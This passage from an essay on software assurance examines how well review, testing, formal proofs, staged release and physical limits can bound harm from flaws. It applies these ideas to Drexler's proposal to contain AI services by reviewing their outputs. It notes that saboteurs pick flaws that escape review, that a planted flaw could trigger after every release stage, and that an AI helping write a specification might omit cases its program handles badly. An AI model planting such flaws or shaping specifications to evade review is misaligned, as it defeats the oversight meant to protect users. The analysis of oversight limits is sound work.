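| Two readers | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| One reader and one tester | 18.9% | 20.6% |
| Five readers | 8.5% | 1.4% |
| Three readers and two testers | 2.5% | 1.8% |

Five readers would miss six times as many faults as the simple multiplication predicts. Most of the misses would be among four faults that about 80% of readers missed. Testers missed the same four only 19% to 42% of the time, which is why replacing two of the readers with testers helps so much.

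The exact percentages mean little because they come from 16 faults and student participants. The faults were also accidental, whereas an attacker who knows that a company both reads and tests its programs can look for a flaw that escapes both. Every reviewer of Pvote missed one such flaw, which had been chosen to survive ordinary election tests.

### Showing that failures are very rare

A manufacturer could also run the program for a long time and see whether it fails. If its chance of failure in each trial is *p*, it will pass *n* independent trials with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is roughly e^(−*np*). This falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. After *n* trials without a failure, the manufacturer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three.

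The 100,000 boilers in the earlier example together run for 876 million hours a year. To expect at most one failure a year, the manufacturer needs a failure rate of at most one per 876 million hours. By the rule of three, the manufacturer would have to test boilers for three times that many hours without a failure to show this, which would take 300 years with 1,000 boilers.

More modest targets are achievable. For 99% confidence, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.6, so *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives 4,600 trials for a failure rate of one in 1,000 and 46,000 for one in 10,000. Engineers completed a test of this kind on the software that protects Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor.

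Aircraft makers face a much stricter standard, usually at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

Repairing each fault as it appears is not enough, because frequent faults show up first and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the known faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They also show that someone who knows only that a program has run for *t* hours without failing should give just even odds that it will run for another *t* hours without failing.

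Review has one advantage here, since a reader can notice a flaw that almost never causes a failure. But the reviewers' reliability also needs evidence. To reduce a 1% risk to one in a million, they would need a detection rate of about 99.99%. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate with seeded flaws would require them to find 30,000 without missing any, and the seeded flaws would have to be as hard to find as the real ones.

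A good track record does not help much either. If a method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds next time at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 100 successes, the next product still has about a 1% chance of falling short, even assuming it resembles the earlier ones.

In a 2011 follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made far more simulated testing possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the program checking the results was correct.

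These are limits on what people can show before software is used, and many programs may be much more reliable than that. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini mention an analysis of FAA records that tentatively estimated that some flight software fails between once per million hours and once per 100 million hours. Airlines and passengers had to fly with the software to produce that evidence.

### Counting harm instead of flaws

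A detection rate gives every flaw the same weight. Suppose a program has 20 flaws, of which 19 would each cost its users $1,000 and one would cost them $10 million. Reviewers who find only the 19 small flaws have a detection rate of 95%, but they have prevented less than 0.2% of the damage.

To estimate the damage that remains after review, one would have to multiply the harm each flaw could do by the probability that reviewers miss it, and add up the results. Littlewood and colleagues similarly weight each fault by how often it makes the program fail when assessing reliability, because a method that is good at finding faults that rarely cause failures may do little to make a program more reliable.

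The correction can raise or lower the estimate, depending on how the severity of an error relates to the difficulty of finding it. In structural engineering, the largest errors are often the easiest to notice, so a checker who finds 60% of errors may prevent more than 60% of the harm. Saboteurs have a strong reason to choose flaws that are both harmful and hard to find, so a checker who finds 60% of those may prevent less than 60% of the harm. In ordinary software, severity and difficulty may be almost unrelated. A company that wants to limit harm would therefore need separate detection rates for severe flaws, but these are rare enough that few companies will have seen many.

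### What a proof leaves to review

Formal verification can avoid some of these statistical limits. Its users write the specification in a mathematical language and prove that the program follows it, and another program checks every step of the proof. *seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, illustrates how this differs from testing with a program that divides the smaller of two numbers by the larger. Two tests, with the pairs (4, 2) and (8, 16), run every line without error, but the program fails on (0, −1) because it divides by zero. A proof has to cover all possible inputs, so nobody can complete one until the programmer removes the bug.

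seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of a system that has full control of the machine. Klein and colleagues proved that its C code follows its specification for every input, assuming that the compiler and hardware, among other things, work correctly. In that case, the kernel cannot crash, and an attacker cannot inject code into it. In their description, the proof removes 7,500 lines of code from what people have to analyse and leaves them the specification and the assumptions.

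seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains. On one type of processor, about 340 lines of low-level code have no proof, nor do about 1,200 lines that start the kernel. The hardware must work as its description says, and devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the kernel. Secrets might still leak through the timing of operations, as they could on the Ariane processor. The compiler is no longer on the list for some processors, because an automatic tool verifies its output. People review the unproved parts of the kernel by hand.

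The specification can still be wrong. As seL4's developers put it, formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems that keep data consistent across several computers. All three came with machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs:

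- Eleven were in the code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system. One system assumed, for example, that a client's request would always arrive in one piece, and its server crashed when part of a request came first.
- Three were in the verification tools. Two of these could make a tool accept an incorrect program.
- Two were in the specifications and the tests based on them.

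Fonseca and colleagues searched for more than eight months and found no bugs in the proved protocols, though systems without proofs often have bugs in their protocols. The bugs they did find were in components that typically had only a few hundred lines, so reviewers of a proved system have much less to read and know where to look. But those reviewers cannot easily estimate how likely they are to miss something. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody records how often a supposedly proved property turns out to be false.

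Mathematics is a more favourable case. *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (The New York Times, 2026) reports that on 26 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI-written refutation of the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long a certain logic problem takes to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, describes the accompanying proof in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P ≠ NP. Both proofs have Lean versions, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

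To accept these theorems, a reader only has to trust Lean and check that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the theorem. The reader doesn't have to trust the AI systems that wrote the proofs or follow the arguments. The formal statement is fairly short and relies on definitions that experts have used for decades. A boiler manufacturer has no comparably settled definition of a safe boiler, and must also check that the proof describes the real sensors and valves accurately.

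### Designing for the check

Klein and colleagues designed a new kernel with the proof in mind, rather than proving an existing one correct. It ran on only one processor, handled interruptions only at a few chosen points, and kept nearly all device-control software outside the kernel. *Design for Validation* proposes the same approach for systems on which lives depend. Engineers should choose a design that they can rigorously validate and whose reliability does not depend directly on quantities that nobody can measure accurately.

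A client can also demand this of an AI service. The client could reject any program that is longer than a set limit, uses unfamiliar features of the language or comes without a proof. The client would then prefer a plain design that people can check to a better-performing one that they can't. Dorschel and colleagues showed that such restrictions need not be expensive by laying out a chip without the cells that look alike under a microscope. But Littlewood and Strigini observe that engineers tend to use software's flexibility to build more complex products with more features. A competitor who accepts the complexity may sell more.

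### Limits after release

A manufacturer can also limit the harm from flaws nobody has found, most dependably by restricting what the product can do. If the boiler program can operate only the valve, no flaw in it can affect the rest of the house's electronics. A mechanical backup valve that sticks one time in 1,000 would reduce the expected 876 failures a year to fewer than one, provided whatever triggers the flaw does not also jam the backup. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical failures in well-separated hardware, but not for programs written by separate teams.

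Limits of this kind work only as long as nobody loosens them. Boeing had a good reason to let MCAS tilt the stabilizer further, but the change removed much of the protection against a false sensor reading.

Releasing a product in stages limits how many people are exposed before problems appear. If the manufacturer sells 1,000 boilers and waits a year before selling more, those boilers will run for a total of 8.76 million hours. The original defect, which occurs once in a million hours, would cause about nine failures in that time, and the manufacturer would almost certainly notice.

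A year without failures would still be only moderately reassuring. By the rule of three, the remaining failure rate could be as high as one in 2.9 million hours, which would mean up to 300 failures in the first year with 100,000 boilers. If the manufacturer first sold only 10,000, there could be up to 30. This limit is three times the factor by which the number of boilers grows, so slower growth gives a tighter limit at each step. But this reasoning works only for flaws that cause failures at a steady rate. A flaw planted to act on a date after the last stage would pass every stage and then affect all the boilers at once.

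Being able to withdraw a product limits how long it can do harm. The defective program would cause about 2.4 failures a day in 100,000 boilers. If the manufacturer recognised the cause and switched off the program everywhere two weeks after the first failure, there would be about 34 more failures instead of hundreds. But this depends on someone recognising the cause in time. After the Lion Air crash, the 737 MAX stayed in service for more than four months, until the second crash. Some products are impossible to withdraw, such as a published design or a program that anyone can copy.

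### From "every product is reviewed" to "its effects are bounded"

Drexler's claim that people can contain AI services by reviewing what they produce needs more than the fact that a review took place. To reach a limit on harm, the argument needs these premises:

1. People review every product before use, and the product in use is the one they reviewed.
2. The specification excludes every seriously harmful behaviour.
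3. The reviewers find every serious departure from the specification, or miss one only with a known, small probability.
4. Whoever decides on the release acts on what the reviewers report.
5. Any flaw that remains can do only limited harm.

The first four premises would be enough if reviewers never missed anything. If reviewers have a small chance of missing something, these premises limit only how likely serious harm is, and the size of that harm depends on the fifth premise.

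**The reviewed product is the one in use.** A company can enforce this automatically by refusing to install any file that lacks the reviewers' approval, and seL4's verified compilation shows that it is possible to have very strong assurance that a running program matches its source code. In practice, the product in use often differs from the one reviewed. The backdoor in XZ Utils depended on an instruction that was missing from the public source code, and Boeing changed MCAS after the safety analysis. Products that continue to learn or receive updates need a new review after each change.

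**The specification excludes serious harm.** The best argument for this premise is that a specification is usually much shorter than the product, so many people can examine it, and one good specification can be reused for many products. But reviewers have to think of harms that nobody has mentioned, and no procedure can establish that they have found them all. The MCAS requirements went through several revisions without anyone correcting the reliance on a single sensor. An AI system that helps write the specification may also leave out the case that its program handles badly.

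**Using detection rates to limit harm assumes that reviewers miss serious flaws only with a known, small probability.** A defender of this assumption can argue that no single method has to be perfect, because readers, testers and proof tools miss different things, and that the risk of discovery may deter a human saboteur. A company could also collect enough data to estimate the probability for accidental flaws in familiar kinds of product. For rare and severe flaws, it would need tens of thousands of examples to show that the probability is very small. Past averages are a poor guide to planted flaws, because the attacker chooses which flaw the reviewers face. A proof avoids much of this problem, but only for properties that somebody has managed to specify.

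**The decision-makers act on the findings.** The remedy when they don't is clear, since a regulator or client can give reviewers the power to stop a release. Without that power, a correct warning may change nothing. In Miami, several people reported the cracks in the footbridge, but the designer's assurance outweighed their reports. A veto also exposes reviewers to pressure, and frequent false alarms would give managers a reason to overrule them.

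**A remaining flaw can do only limited harm.** This premise has the strongest support when the limit is physical or very simple, because such a limit holds whatever the flaw is and however it got there. The limit still needs a review, but a mechanical valve or a short list of permissions is far easier to check than the program behind it. But many products are useful because of the same powers that make them dangerous. A flight control system must be able to move the aircraft's control surfaces, and a payment program must be able to send money. The harm that each limit allows also adds up across products. A thousand products that can each do a million dollars of damage could together do a billion, and if one AI system designed them all, the same flaw may be in every one.
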